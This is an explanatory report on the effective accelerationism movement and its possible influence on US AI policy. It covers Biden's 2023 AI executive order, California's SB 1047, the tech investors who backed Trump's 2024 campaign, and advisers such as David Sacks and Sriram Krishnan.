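# Effective accelerationism in US politics since the 2024 election

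## Effective accelerationism and US AI policy before the 2024 election

Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is a movement whose members want technology, and artificial intelligence (AI) above all, to advance as fast as possible with little restraint. It began among pseudonymous posters on Twitter in 2022 and reached Silicon Valley investors in 2023. After Donald Trump won the presidency in November 2024, investors and advisers who shared much of the movement's outlook took posts in his administration or advised it, and it undid much of the AI policy it had inherited. People disagree about how much the movement contributed to these changes, often because they apply the term "accelerationist" to different people.

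### Origins and claims

In May 2022, an account called Beff Jezos (a play on Amazon founder Jeff Bezos) tweeted "Introducing effective accelerationism", according to *Tech Strikes Back* in The New Atlantis. In December 2023, Forbes identified the man behind the account as Guillaume Verdon, a physicist and former Google quantum computing engineer. Later that month, *Jeff Bezos and Elon Musk are shaping our future in outer space* (Mollman, 2023) named him as one of the movement's leaders. His main collaborator posted as Bayeslord.

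Verdon and Bayeslord described the origin of the name in a live audio conversation on Twitter, recorded in an unofficial transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). They said that a few people, sometimes five or ten, would talk at three or four in the morning and bond by mocking effective altruists and AI safety researchers. Verdon thought that a poster called Zesty had coined "e/acc" to troll them. Bayeslord called it a joke label and said that the beliefs behind it "were already there in a lot of people". Bayeslord also attributed some of its spread to vagueness, because the founders posted principles without long defences, which left critics little to attack.

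Effective altruism (EA), the target of the joke, is a movement that uses evidence to work out how to do the most good. Some of its members concluded that advanced AI could escape human control or even wipe out humanity, and they have put money and people into AI safety, the work of preventing serious harm from AI. Many safety researchers have no tie to EA, though, and much of EA concerns global health or animals. Bayeslord's alarm came from a 2019 paper by the philosopher Nick Bostrom on technologies that could let a few people devastate civilisation. Bayeslord, "super paraphrasing", took Bostrom to recommend global surveillance and a world government, but Bostrom was discussing what safety would require if such technologies appeared. Meanwhile Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency billionaire and EA donor, was gaining political influence. Accelerationists came to call people who warn of catastrophe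 "doomers" and those who want to slow down "decels".

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, from July 2022, is the founders' fullest early statement. It starts from the thermodynamic claim that matter tends to arrange itself to capture free energy and turn it into entropy. Life does this, and intelligent life does it better. The essay counts capitalism as a form of intelligence too, because it steers resources towards whatever helps civilisation grow. The political argument borrows a theorem from the biologist Ronald Fisher, which Verdon states as saying that a population's average fitness changes at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness. On this argument, regulation slows adaptation by suppressing variance, so governments should leave markets to discover what a new technology is good for. The envisioned end point is a "technocapital singularity", in which intelligence spreads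 to the stars on non-biological hardware. Verdon calls himself a post-humanist and professes "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate".

Even if the universe favours energy-hungry civilisations, it doesn't follow that anyone ought to help. A reader commenting on the notes illustrated this with a doctor who declines to treat a woman's cancer because her decaying body will return nutrients to the soil. Fisher's theorem concerns inherited fitness in breeding populations, and Verdon extends it to companies and cultures by analogy. Only the claim about variance has consequences for policy, and it depends on the losses being recoverable. In the 2023 conversation Verdon granted that more variance brings more potential for downside as well as upside. When a start-up fails, its backers lose money and others learn from it. Safety researchers worry about a failure that leaves nobody able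 to learn, and much of the dispute is over whether AI could cause one.

### Andreessen's manifesto

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the browser company Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), took part in the same conversation. He said he wasn't sure he was "a full effective accelerationist" but called himself an "un-ironic" accelerationist. He argued that society's main problem since the 1970s had been stagnation, and that it needed to accelerate as hard as it could. Verdon agreed that this was e/acc.

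Seven months later, on 16 October 2023, Andreessen published a long essay on his firm's website. Andreessen (2023), in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, declared "We believe in accelerationism", by which he meant the deliberate propulsion of technological development. Any slowing of AI would cost lives, he wrote, and he called deaths that AI could have prevented "a form of murder". He described a six-decade "demoralization campaign" against technology and gave its aliases, among them "existential risk", "trust and safety" and "tech ethics". In place of endnotes he named "patron saints", and the list opens with @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord. (It is alphabetical, and the @ sign sorts first.)

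The ideas changed as they reached this larger audience. Andreessen left out Verdon's indifference to the human form and called the union of markets and technology perhaps "the most pro-human thing there is". He also wrote that America and its allies should be strong, and that their economic, cultural and military strength all "flow from technological strength". Verdon's notes, which discuss civilisations and free energy, contain no such argument. Because the version that investors read in 2023 already included a case for national power, it is hard to distinguish e/acc from ordinary arguments about American competitiveness in later years.

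Andreessen insisted that techno-optimism was "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, rejected that claim the next day, and Andreessen's essay is hard to read as apolitical when it lists "statism" and "regulatory capture" among its enemies. 404 Media's *Big Tech Backed Trump for Acceleration. They Got a Decel President Instead* credits Andreessen only with formalising a position that was already popular among technology executives and e/acc posters. That fits Bayeslord's earlier remark about beliefs in search of a name. Andreessen added the standing of a famous investor and the platform of his firm.

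### Label, adjacency and the broad sense

Reporting on this subject often calls everyone involved an accelerationist. *Trump 2.0 Runs on Tech Accelerationism* (Metcalf, 2025), for example, groups Verdon, Andreessen and Elon Musk with Nick Land, the British philosopher behind an older and darker accelerationism, and Curtis Yarvin, a blogger who has proposed handing the country to a chief executive who would rule as a monarch. Jacob Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, defines accelerationism as the hastening of institutional collapse. The links are real up to a point, since Verdon and Andreessen both cite Land. But in 2023 Andreessen said that most accelerationists wanted "to break things", while he wanted growth. Even if readers doubt his account, a definition based on Land does not automatically fit an investor who wants lighter rules.

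Three groups need separate names.

- **People who used the label.** Verdon and Bayeslord belong here, and so does Andreessen, who put e/acc in his Twitter biography, as Metcalf notes. Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, added it to his profile too.
- **People adjacent to e/acc.** They share its themes, allies or vocabulary without a documented claim to the name. Joe Lonsdale, an investor who co-founded the data company Palantir, had Verdon on his podcast, and Lonsdale recommended e/acc to his audience as "the antidote" to a culture sour on technology. Praise of that kind makes him an ally. It doesn't by itself make him a member.
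- **Accelerationists in the broad sense.** Anyone who wants AI development sped up and lightly regulated counts. A senator worried about China may qualify, or an economist who dislikes licensing of every kind, and neither need ever have heard of Beff Jezos.

The difference matters because claiming that e/acc influenced policy means claiming that policy would otherwise have been different. Showing that accelerationists in the broad sense ran US AI policy in 2025 would tell us almost nothing about e/acc's influence, because plenty of people in American politics favoured fast growth and light regulation long before May 2022. But a search for officials with "e/acc" in their profiles could find none even if the movement had shaped many officials' views, since allies who never use the name can also spread its ideas. The founders themselves blurred the boundary, as the definition Verdon approved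 in 2023 is very nearly the broad one. And if Bayeslord was right that the beliefs came before the label, some of what looks like e/acc's influence reflects earlier beliefs that the movement and policymakers both drew on.

### Biden's AI order

On 30 October 2023, two weeks after the manifesto, President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, a long order consisting mostly of instructions to federal agencies. Accelerationists later wanted it revoked. Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

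Its main binding duty on AI developers sits in section 4.2 of the text, printed in the Federal Register's *Executive Order 14110* (2023). Biden relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets a president demand information from industry for the sake of national defence. Under it the Commerce Department was to require reports from companies developing "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious risk to security, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons. Companies had to report:

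- their training activities, and how they protected them from attack;
- who owned and held the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and how they guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to bring out a model's dangerous abilities and flaws.

Until the department set its own technical conditions, the reporting duty covered any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Owners of computing clusters with a theoretical capacity of at least 10²⁰ operations per second had to report those too. At full capacity, a 10²⁰ cluster would take 10⁶ seconds, or about eleven and a half days, to reach the 10²⁶ threshold.

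The section required developers to inform the government. They did not need a licence or permission to release a model, and the section set no minimum level of safety for models. Until official testing guidance existed, a company only had to give the government the results of any red-team tests it had run on certain listed dangers.

The reporting requirements applied to few companies. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sent a mandatory survey to developers on 26 January 2024 and proposed quarterly reporting that September. In the proposal, published in the Federal Register (2024), the bureau estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and judged that the computing threshold exceeded "all or virtually all models in use". It expected the paperwork to take 5,000 hours a year across all new respondents. The public had until 11 October to comment,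 so quarterly reporting was still only a proposal less than four weeks before the election.

Biden's policy also reflected concern for competitiveness. Besides citing dangers, the bureau wanted to know whether the government should "stimulate development" of such models so that American defence suppliers could stay internationally competitive.

Other parts of the order set rules for federal agencies. The White House budget office had 150 days to issue guidance requiring each agency to appoint a chief AI officer and follow minimum practices wherever its use of AI affected people's rights or safety. Those practices included, where appropriate, notice to the people affected, continuous monitoring and human review of adverse decisions. The guidance did not cover national security systems, and it affected companies mainly as suppliers to the government.

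Many of the remaining safety provisions called for studies and voluntary guidance. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce agency, had 270 days to write guidelines on safe development and red-teaming. The Treasury had to publish a report on AI and cybersecurity in finance. Biden also told Commerce to propose regulations requiring American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models, and told officials to work towards making safety guidelines compulsory in critical infrastructure. Both measures needed further action before they could bind anyone outside government.

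The Department of Commerce announced the AI Safety Institute separately from Biden's executive order, on 1 November 2023, according to the law firm Akin Gump's summary, *Department of Commerce to Launch US Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). The institute would be part of NIST. According to the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), it would evaluate the most advanced models, develop standards and provide places to test, in support of the department's work under the order. It had no power to block a model's release. A year later, the department reported that it had staffed the institute and gathered a safety consortium of about 280 members. Because the department had set up the institute, revoking Biden's order would not by itself close it.

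### California's SB 1047

In August 2024, the California Legislature tried to go further with *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), which would have regulated conduct as well as disclosure. The bill used the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations, together with a training cost above $100 million. Before training began, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and the ability to shut the model down completely. The bill would have banned the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack on infrastructure doing $500 million of damage. It would also have required outside audits from 2026 and allowed the state's attorney general to sue.

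The technology industry fought the bill with "an intense lobbying campaign" (Brice, 2024, *California's governor vetoes controversial AI safety bill*), and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. In his veto message, Newsom (2024) objected that a model's size and cost were a poor guide to its danger, since smaller, specialised models might be just as harmful. But he rejected the view that there was "no problem here to solve" and wrote that safety protocols "must be adopted".

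### Four kinds of evidence

Accelerationists' approval of an outcome is therefore weak evidence that they caused it, and claims about e/acc's role in events after November 2024 need more specific evidence.

An appointment shows that a person had access to policy decisions, and it is stronger evidence of e/acc influence if that person used the e/acc label or worked closely with people who did. But an official may also have investments, party loyalties or older convictions that favor the same policies, and then the appointment alone can't establish whether e/acc or one of these other motives shaped the official's decisions.

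Distinctive language in official texts is good evidence of effective accelerationism's influence. If "decel" or "techno-capital" appeared in a presidential document, it would be hard to explain without the movement. "Innovation" and "leadership" are not evidence of influence, because Biden's order is full of both. Even when a phrase is distinctive, a speechwriter may have added it as decoration after others had settled the policy.

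Effective accelerationism (e/acc) could not have influenced US AI policy before May 2022, and any influence through the "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" more realistically began in October 2023. Trump's 2019 order on American leadership in AI, for example, predates the movement. E/acc could still have strengthened an older policy or made it a higher priority, but anyone who claims this has to identify what changed.

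**Who won when aims conflicted** is the most telling of the four, but cases are scarcer. Investors, national security officials and party strategists can all back the repeal of a rule for different reasons, so the repeal doesn't show which of them mattered. The sale of advanced chips to China divides them, because a seller wants the market and a China hawk wants to deny China the technology. A state law that protects children from chatbots also divides them if the party's own voters support it. When a president has to disappoint one ally to satisfy another, his choice gives some indication of their relative influence.

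## How technology investors joined Trump's 2024 campaign

Marc Andreessen backed the Democrat in five presidential elections between 1996 and 2016, according to The Free Press's *Marc Andreessen on AI, Tech, Censorship, and Dining with Trump*. In July 2024, he and Ben Horowitz, his co-founder at a16z, endorsed Trump, citing the Biden administration's policies on taxes, cryptocurrency, AI and company takeovers.

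Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) started spending on politics before either of its founders chose a presidential candidate. Axios' *Tech's billionaires warm to Trump* (2024) reports that the firm said in late 2023 that its partners would begin donating to politicians they saw as "advancing technology". *The "Little Tech Agenda" is Just Self-Serving Nonsense* (Karpf, 2024) puts the total by July 2024 at nearly $50 million. Most of it went to Fairshake, the crypto industry's largest campaign group, so the firm's first big political outlay served crypto more than AI. Fairshake spent $10 million against Katie Porter and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, both Democratic House members, in their congressional primaries.

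### The Little Tech Agenda

On 5 July 2024 the two founders set out their complaints in an essay. "Little Tech" is their term for start-ups, and Andreessen and Horowitz (2024), in *The Little Tech Agenda*, called bad government policy the "#1 threat" to them. They promised to support or oppose politicians regardless of party, and gave six examples of hostility to start-ups:

- regulators were using investigations, prosecutions and threats against new industries such as blockchain, the technology behind cryptocurrencies;
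- regulators were getting a green light to do the same to AI;
- regulators were pressing banks to cut off start-ups they disliked;
- regulators were blocking large companies from buying start-ups;
- defence and intelligence agencies favoured big, established suppliers;
- the government was proposing a tax on unrealised capital gains, meaning the rise in value of assets that the owner hasn't sold.

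Only one of the six complaints is about AI, and it concerns something the founders expected more than something regulators had done. They don't mention Biden's AI order in the essay. A venture capital firm earns much of its money when a larger company buys a start-up it has funded, so blocked takeovers hurt it directly, though the complaint about them is an odd one for opponents of big companies to make. Techdirt's *VC Bros Claimed They Backed Trump To Protect AI* found the "little tech" theme hollow because Andreessen had sat on Meta's board for years.

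The founders also wanted factories rebuilt around automation and AI, new companies making autonomous weapons, more nuclear power, more high-skilled immigration, and government help for American technology companies against "a hostile China and a regulation-crazed EU". They presented these policies as the way to a "Second American Century".

The Little Tech Agenda doesn't mention accelerationism, although Andreessen had declared his belief in it the previous October. In Marketplace's *Trump's election syncs up with tech backlash against gloom and guilt* (2025), Nadia Asparouhova, a writer who follows the e/acc subculture, suggested that the label had probably peaked in 2024 and given way to a more general confidence across the industry. If so, e/acc may have influenced the essay even though the word is absent, but an investor who had never heard of e/acc could also have written it.

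### The White House meetings of May 2024

Since endorsing Trump, Andreessen has given AI a much larger role in his explanation for the endorsement. He bases this on a trip he and Horowitz took to Washington in May 2024 to raise their concerns about AI. He said they couldn't see Biden and met senior White House staff instead.

In July, Andreessen said that he and Horowitz had warned officials that regulating AI itself, rather than its uses, could mean banning kinds of mathematics. In an account he called "verbatim", the officials replied that the government had made whole areas of physics secret in the nuclear era and could do the same to mathematics. In November he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that officials had said AI would come down to "two or three companies" under government control and that nobody should bother founding a start-up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Why this tech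 billionaire left a White House meeting last spring*. Rogan asked what you do after a meeting like that. "You go endorse Donald Trump!" Andreessen replied. TechCrunch's *Why Marc Andreessen was ‘very scared’ after meeting with the Biden administration* (2024) reported that in December he told the journalist Bari Weiss the meetings had been "absolutely horrifying".

Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, answered in March 2025, when Klein (2025), in *The Government Knows AGI is Coming*, played him a recording of the claim. Buchanan said he had met Andreessen once, and that Andreessen had talked about start-ups and competitiveness. He then defended the administration's record:

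- Biden's order had a long section on competition, and guidance on government purchasing told agencies to buy AI from a wide variety of vendors.
- The administration had studied open-weight models, which anyone can download and adapt, and concluded in mid-2024 that there was not yet evidence to justify restricting them.
- The duty to share safety test results, the nearest thing to regulation that Buchanan thought they had imposed, fell on only the top few labs. Those labs had not asked for it, he said, and some disliked it.

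He also conceded that the cost of building ever larger models pushes the industry towards big companies, and said the administration had tried to resist this.

Buchanan did not say whether a colleague had used the words Andreessen reported. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, came closer to a denial. According to TechCrunch, he said he had been in meetings with the administration and other companies and had never heard such a plan. Altman had an interest in saying so, since OpenAI would presumably have been one of the two or three companies left.

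Andreessen's remarks in July fit poorly with his later account that officials told him in May they wanted two or three companies. In July he said that Biden's policy would create "an OPEC of AI", a reference to the oil producers' cartel, and asked whether officials were acting out of "ignorance" or "malevolence". If they had told him their plan in May, he would already have known the answer. The question may have been rhetorical, or he may have been holding details back, and the record of Biden's first term cannot disprove a claim about plans for a second. But the evidence that such a plan existed is Andreessen's own recollection, which he told most fully after Trump had won. David Sacks, an investor who became Trump's AI czar, was still promoting the Weiss interview in March 2026, according to the advocacy group MRC Free Speech America (2026).

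### Fundraising and endorsements

Sacks had moved towards Trump earlier in the summer than the a16z founders did. A former PayPal executive, he co-hosts the podcast *All-In* with other technology investors. Trump attended a fundraiser at Sacks's home and appeared on the podcast in June. The Washington Post's *Trump Allies Draft AI Order to Launch 'Manhattan Projects' for Defense* (2024) reports that Trump told the hosts that Silicon Valley "geniuses" had explained to him how much energy the country would need to compete with China in AI. After Trump left, Sacks's co-host Chamath Palihapitiya suggested that Trump could build a cabinet out of such people. Fortune (2025) traced Trump's whole alliance with Silicon Valley to these podcasting investors.

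After a gunman tried to kill Trump on 13 July, Elon Musk and the hedge fund manager Bill Ackman endorsed him. On 16 July Andreessen and Horowitz released a 90-minute podcast explaining why they also supported Trump. *Andreessen Horowitz founders endorse Trump* (Hetzner, 2024) groups their reasons into taxes, AI and crypto.

The first issue was tax. As Hetzner describes it, Biden's Treasury wanted to tax unrealised gains at 25% a year for people worth more than $100 million. Andreessen objected that a founder's wealth is mostly shares in a private company, which rise on paper at each funding round but are hard to sell. On that description, a founder whose stake gained $200 million would owe $50 million in cash. He argued that founders would have to keep selling parts of their companies, and that many would go to work for Google instead. "Venture capital just ends," he said. He called the proposal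 "the final straw", which is hard to reconcile with what he told Rogan four months later about the AI meeting.

The founders accused the Securities and Exchange Commission of acting outside the law by punishing crypto companies case by case. They also objected to Biden's veto of a bill that would have made it easier for banks to hold customers' crypto. Horowitz condemned an "un-American crypto crackdown", and Quartz reported that both men called crypto an "emotional" issue in the election. They had invested heavily in the technology. Hetzner notes that they did not mention Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud, which had helped prompt the scrutiny.

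On AI, the investors asked for the repeal of Biden's executive order. Andreessen's cartel argument doesn't fit that order well, because the order didn't decide who could run a large computing cluster and its reporting requirements didn't apply to most start-ups. His better argument was that a government that begins by collecting information may later restrict what companies can build.

The founders had also talked to Trump about AI over dinner. According to Sherwood News, Horowitz recalled Trump saying that AI was "very scary" but that "if we don't win, China wins". This argument appeals to national rivalry and starts with the kind of fear that e/acc mocks. AI was a small part of Trump's public campaign. Fortune (2024) noted that he mentioned it once in his 92-minute convention speech, and only to say how much electricity it would need.

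On 17 July, Sacks posted a list of Trump's supporters in technology with the message "Come on in, the water's warm", as Fortune (2024) reported. The list included the investor Peter Thiel; Palmer Luckey, founder of the weapons company Anduril; and Joe Lonsdale, who had recommended e/acc to his podcast audience. According to The Free Press, Andreessen later gave at least $4.5 million to pro-Trump super PACs, which can raise unlimited sums. Horowitz hedged, telling his staff in October that he and his wife planned a "significant" donation to Kamala Harris, by then Trump's opponent. He called it a personal gift to a friend of many years, according to Fortune (2024).

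### The promise to repeal Biden's AI order

By the time of the podcast, the Republicans had already promised what the investors wanted on AI. The party's national committee approved a new platform on 8 July 2024, and convention delegates adopted it a week later, according to Ballotpedia's *The Republican Party Platform, 2024*. Defense One's *Trump pledges to ax Biden’s AI-safety order* (2024) quotes the platform's passage on AI: "We will repeal Joe Biden’s dangerous Executive Order that hinders AI Innovation". The platform says the order "imposes Radical Leftwing ideas" on the technology, and that Republicans instead support "AI Development rooted in Free Speech and Human Flourishing". Its promises on crypto were more specific. Republicans pledged to protect people's right to mine Bitcoin and hold their own digital assets, and they opposed a central bank digital currency, as Broadband Breakfast's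 *GOP 2024 Platform Talks Tech* reported.

Horowitz read the AI promise aloud on a podcast and said it "sounds like a good plan to me", adding that he and Andreessen had discussed the proposals with Trump at the dinner. Trump had already made the promise before the dinner, at a December 2023 rally in Cedar Rapids, Iowa. "I will cancel Biden’s artificial intelligence executive order", he said, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump vows to cancel Biden executive order on AI*. He also promised to "ban the use of AI to censor the speech of American citizens". His complaint was about censorship, though Biden's order barely addressed online speech beyond calling for watermarks and standards for AI-generated content.

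Established conservative groups had started even sooner. The Americans for Prosperity foundation (2024) demanded government records on Biden's AI order on 14 November 2023, two weeks after he signed it, and filed a formal complaint when none arrived. By late January, industry lobbyists, Republican lawmakers and conservative activists were all attacking Biden's use of the Defense Production Act, according to AllSides' *Conservatives prepare attack on Biden’s AI order* (2024). At a U.S. House hearing, the opening speaker objected that Congress had never authorised the administration to regulate AI differently from other technologies, and warned against stifling innovation. Some critics wanted less than full repeal. In *Chilson Testimony*, Chilson (2024) told a House committee that Biden was on solid ground in managing the government's own use of AI, but objected to section 4.2, which set reporting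 duties for companies.

The platform's wording combines these two lines of attack. "Free Speech" and "Radical Leftwing ideas" continue Trump's theme from Iowa. "Hinders AI Innovation" is closer to what the investors were saying, but the industry and House Republicans had been saying it for months. Center for AI Policy's *How to Advance 'Human Flourishing' in the GOP's Approach to AI* (2024) suggested the Vatican and the Chicago School of economics as possible sources of the phrase "Human Flourishing", and neither has much to do with e/acc. The investors did not originate the promise, though they may have made it firmer or given Trump a second reason to care about it.

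The known details of the drafting also point to Trump's own circle. The RNC (2024) announced in May that Randy Evans, Russ Vought and Ed Martin would officially lead the platform committee, but they and the delegates had little say over the text. Staff sealed the delegates' phones in pouches before handing out a draft that Trump's team had prepared, and the committee endorsed it within hours, according to *How Trump Dominated His Own Party on a New G.O.P. Platform*. Trump had dictated parts of it. Two of his speechwriters, Vince Haley and Ross Worthington, had produced most of his campaign's policy statements, according to Axios' *Trump's new policy wonks are proteges of Stephen Miller and Newt Gingrich* (2024). It is uncertain who wrote the sentence on AI, and the party did not explain to Defense One why it wanted the order repealed.

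A source at a technology trade association told Defense One that repealing the order would "likely be inconsequential", except for its effect on the continuing reports under the Defense Production Act, because many of the order's deadlines had already passed. Divyansh Kaushik, a policy adviser, expected more harm, saying that without the information in those reports the government would lack what it needed to write good rules later.

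### Plans for a replacement

The investors were more clearly involved in planning what should follow repeal. In spring 2024, Jacob Helberg and his associates were preparing an executive order to dismantle Biden's AI rules under a possible Trump presidency, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Daily Herald. Helberg led Hill and Valley, a network of technology investors and lawmakers. The group also planned to push for government AI grants and contracts, which could benefit many of its members. Helberg declined to comment on the order.

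In July the Post obtained another draft, and it does not link the two. Staff of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank run by former Trump officials, had worked on this one, according to an unnamed source. Its authors proposed:

- a series of "Manhattan Projects" to develop military technology;
- an immediate review of "unnecessary and burdensome regulations";
- "industry-led" agencies to evaluate AI models and protect them from foreign adversaries.

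The draft included a section titled "Make America First in AI". Accelerationists could welcome its review of regulations, but its military projects would have the state choose what to build, which Verdon's 2022 notes leave to markets. The draft would also have kept the testing of AI models, with industry leading it.

The institute said the document did not represent its official position and that it did not coordinate with any campaign. E&E News' *Inside the other think tank orbiting Trump world* reported that the institute had started drafting more than 50 executive orders on various subjects. In it, Trump's former press secretary Sean Spicer compared such proposals to a restaurant menu from which a president may order nothing. The Heritage Foundation was also drafting AI policies as part of Project 2025, its plan for a second Trump term. Trump's campaign told the Post that no policy was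 official unless it came from Trump or an authorised member of his team.

By his December interview with Weiss, Andreessen had spent about half his time since the 5 November election at Mar-a-Lago, Trump's Florida club, where he could make his case in person.

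## The advisers who brought accelerationist views into government

Andreessen advised the new administration from outside, and several people from his circle joined it. In December 2024 Trump named David Sacks White House AI and crypto czar and made Sriram Krishnan, who had worked at a16z, a senior adviser on AI. Scott Kupor, a16z's first employee, became head of the federal personnel office. Two other officials involved in AI policy had different backgrounds. Michael Kratsios had been the US chief technology officer in Trump's first term, and Emil Michael had been an executive at the ride-hailing company Uber.

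Of these six men, only Andreessen is known to have used the e/acc label. Sacks is e/acc-adjacent because he shares the movement's opponents, allies and some of its vocabulary. Krishnan and Kupor have a weaker connection, mainly through their old employer. Kratsios comes from a Republican tradition of technology policy that is older than e/acc. Michael is the hardest to classify.

### David Sacks as czar

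Sacks, nicknamed the "czar", was formally Special Advisor for AI and Crypto, a post that needed no Senate vote and gave him no power to issue regulations or command an agency. His influence depended on Trump listening to him. *The All-In-ification of Trump's AI agenda* (Basu, 2026) describes the premise behind the agenda Sacks helped build as moving fast, clearing away regulatory barriers and treating China, rather than catastrophe, as the overriding threat. Sacks and Kratsios both signed the AI Action Plan of July 2025.

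In November 2025 Sacks appeared on a16z's podcast with Andreessen and Horowitz. a16z's summary of the episode, *David Sacks* (2025), lists a "regulatory capture playbook" that certain AI companies were pushing, and open source as "America's secret weapon". Regulatory capture means companies shape the rules to keep out smaller rivals. Andreessen had made much the same argument in 2024, when he accused Biden's officials of building a cartel. By late 2025 his side held the White House, and the accusation was now aimed at the AI companies that wanted regulation.

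Sacks continued to take this position after leaving office. When researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026 with warnings about safety, Sacks suggested that someone had "orchestrated" the resignation, according to *David Sacks paints AI panic as political ploy for major players* (Hallas, 2026). "I think this is becoming a panic," he said that month in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

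These are mostly claims about motive. Public alarm about AI might be justified even if a company profits from it, so Sacks would need a separate argument that the danger is small. Similarly, his critics point out that he stood to gain from light regulation, which is a reason to check his arguments carefully but doesn't refute them.

### Special government employees and Sacks's investments

Sacks founded the venture capital firm Craft Ventures in 2017, and he could keep up private work while advising Trump because he was a "special government employee". Congress created this category so that the government could borrow outside experts for short periods. Senator Warren's office (2025) set out the rules in a letter about Sacks that September:

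- A special government employee performs temporary duties on no more than 130 days in any 365.
- A day counts if the government pays the person for it, or if the person does more than trivial work.
- The ethics rules are looser than for regular staff. A private employer may even pay the person for time spent working for the government.

The short service is the justification for the looser rules. Someone who worked five days a week would use up 130 days in 26 weeks, but Sacks held his post for about fourteen months. Institute for Family Studies' *David Sacks is no longer the White House AI and Crypto Czar* (2026) notes that this raised questions about why he was still there. Mitchell (2026) answers in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar* that he did not serve the days consecutively. If he worked just 130 days across the whole period, the chief architect of a national AI policy averaged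 only about two days a week.

One strict rule does apply to special government employees, who may not take part "personally and substantially" in government matters where they have a financial interest, as Curi (2026) explains in *Trump wants an "AI Force" to fight "doomers"*. An adviser with investments can sell them, or the White House can grant a waiver if it judges that the interest is unlikely to affect the integrity of the adviser's work. White House lawyers gave Sacks a waiver for crypto on 5 March 2025, after he and Craft had sold more than $200 million of crypto-related holdings. He also took steps that year to sell stakes in some other companies.

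Sacks still kept many technology investments. In November 2025 The New York Times counted 708 in his financial disclosures, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI that his policies could help. Sacks called the article a "nothing burger" and said he had already debunked its accusations in detail. His spokeswoman said he had followed the rules and that government service had cost him money. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), from the watchdog group Revolving Door Project, went further than the Times and accused him of steering AI policy to the industry's benefit.

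The count doesn't show that he chose any policy to enrich himself. He may have invested in AI because he already believed in it, and a waiver or a sale can make a conflict lawful. But an investor with hundreds of stakes in AI companies would gain from almost any policy that helped the industry, so his financial interest and accelerationist beliefs would lead him to the same decisions. This makes it hard to attribute what he did in office to e/acc.

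### The GENIUS Act

Sacks's job also covered crypto, where his approach to regulation was quite different. According to Sandmark's *David Sacks Steps Down as Trump’s AI, Crypto Czar* (2026), he oversaw early work on the GENIUS Act, a law on stablecoins that Trump signed in July 2025. A stablecoin is a digital token that its issuer promises to redeem at a fixed price, usually one dollar. If holders doubt the assets backing that promise, they may all try to redeem their tokens at once, as in a run on a bank.

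Under the act, only approved issuers may offer stablecoins in the United States. An issuer must hold at least a dollar of cash or safe short-term assets, such as Treasury bills, for every dollar of stablecoins. It must publish the make-up of its reserves each month, and it may not pay interest to holders.

The act sets up a licensing system with safety requirements for a product that previously had no federal law of its own, although Sandmark describes Sacks's stance as deregulatory. The crypto industry wanted the act because, with a statute, companies know in advance what is legal. Andreessen and Horowitz had complained in 2024 that regulators were punishing crypto companies case by case. Banks and large retailers are also more willing to use a product once Congress has approved it.

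Verdon's argument that regulation suppresses useful variation would count against licensing stablecoins as much as licensing AI models. Sacks supported licensing stablecoins but opposed anything similar for AI models. He could defend the difference by pointing out that regulators understand bank runs well and have no comparable experience with advanced AI. Still, his positions look more like those of an adviser who backs whatever rules investors find useful than those of one who applies e/acc's principles.

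### Krishnan, Kupor, Michael and Kratsios

Krishnan worked full time on policy in the White House. He had worked at Facebook and Twitter before a16z, and he advised Elon Musk on reshaping Twitter after Musk bought it in 2022. The American Conservative's *Senior AI Advisor to Leave Trump Administration* calls him instrumental in crafting the December 2025 executive order that sought to limit state regulation of AI. After Sacks left in March 2026, Krishnan, in Curi's words, "carried the torch" for him in the White House.

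Krishnan announced his own departure that June without giving a reason. He said he wanted to help "tackle some of the large challenges facing America" related to AI, The Jerusalem Post reported. Trump was then considering whether the government should acquire stakes in AI companies, an idea far from e/acc, though Krishnan didn't link his departure to it. Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council, which coordinates the president's economic policy, became the aide closest to the two men's views, according to Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center*. Baasch had worked with both of them on overriding state AI laws, so that effort still had a supporter on the White House staff.

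Kupor has the longest tie to Andreessen, but his formal role has the least to do with AI. He has a degree in public policy and directs the Office of Personnel Management, which sets hiring and employment rules for the federal civil service. The post gives him influence over whom agencies recruit but no authority over AI companies. His years at a16z are good evidence that Andreessen has a friend in government, but much weaker evidence of what Kupor thinks about AI risk, and even weaker evidence of whether he accepts the thermodynamic arguments for accelerationism.

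Michael has more direct power. As under secretary for research and engineering, he is the chief technology officer of the Pentagon, a large buyer of AI. In early 2026 he represented the Pentagon in a public fight with Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic and one of the industry's best-known voices on AI risk. Accelerationists dislike Amodei too, but a defence official can fall out with a supplier for reasons unrelated to how fast AI should develop. Without a clearer statement of his views, Michael counts at most as an accelerationist in the broad sense.

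Kratsios's career is the best evidence that the administration didn't need e/acc to want rapid AI development. He was already helping to run federal technology policy when Trump signed his 2019 order on American leadership in AI, before e/acc existed. He does have his own links to Silicon Valley. He was chief of staff at the investor Peter Thiel's firm before Trump's first term, and between the two terms he worked at Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI developers.

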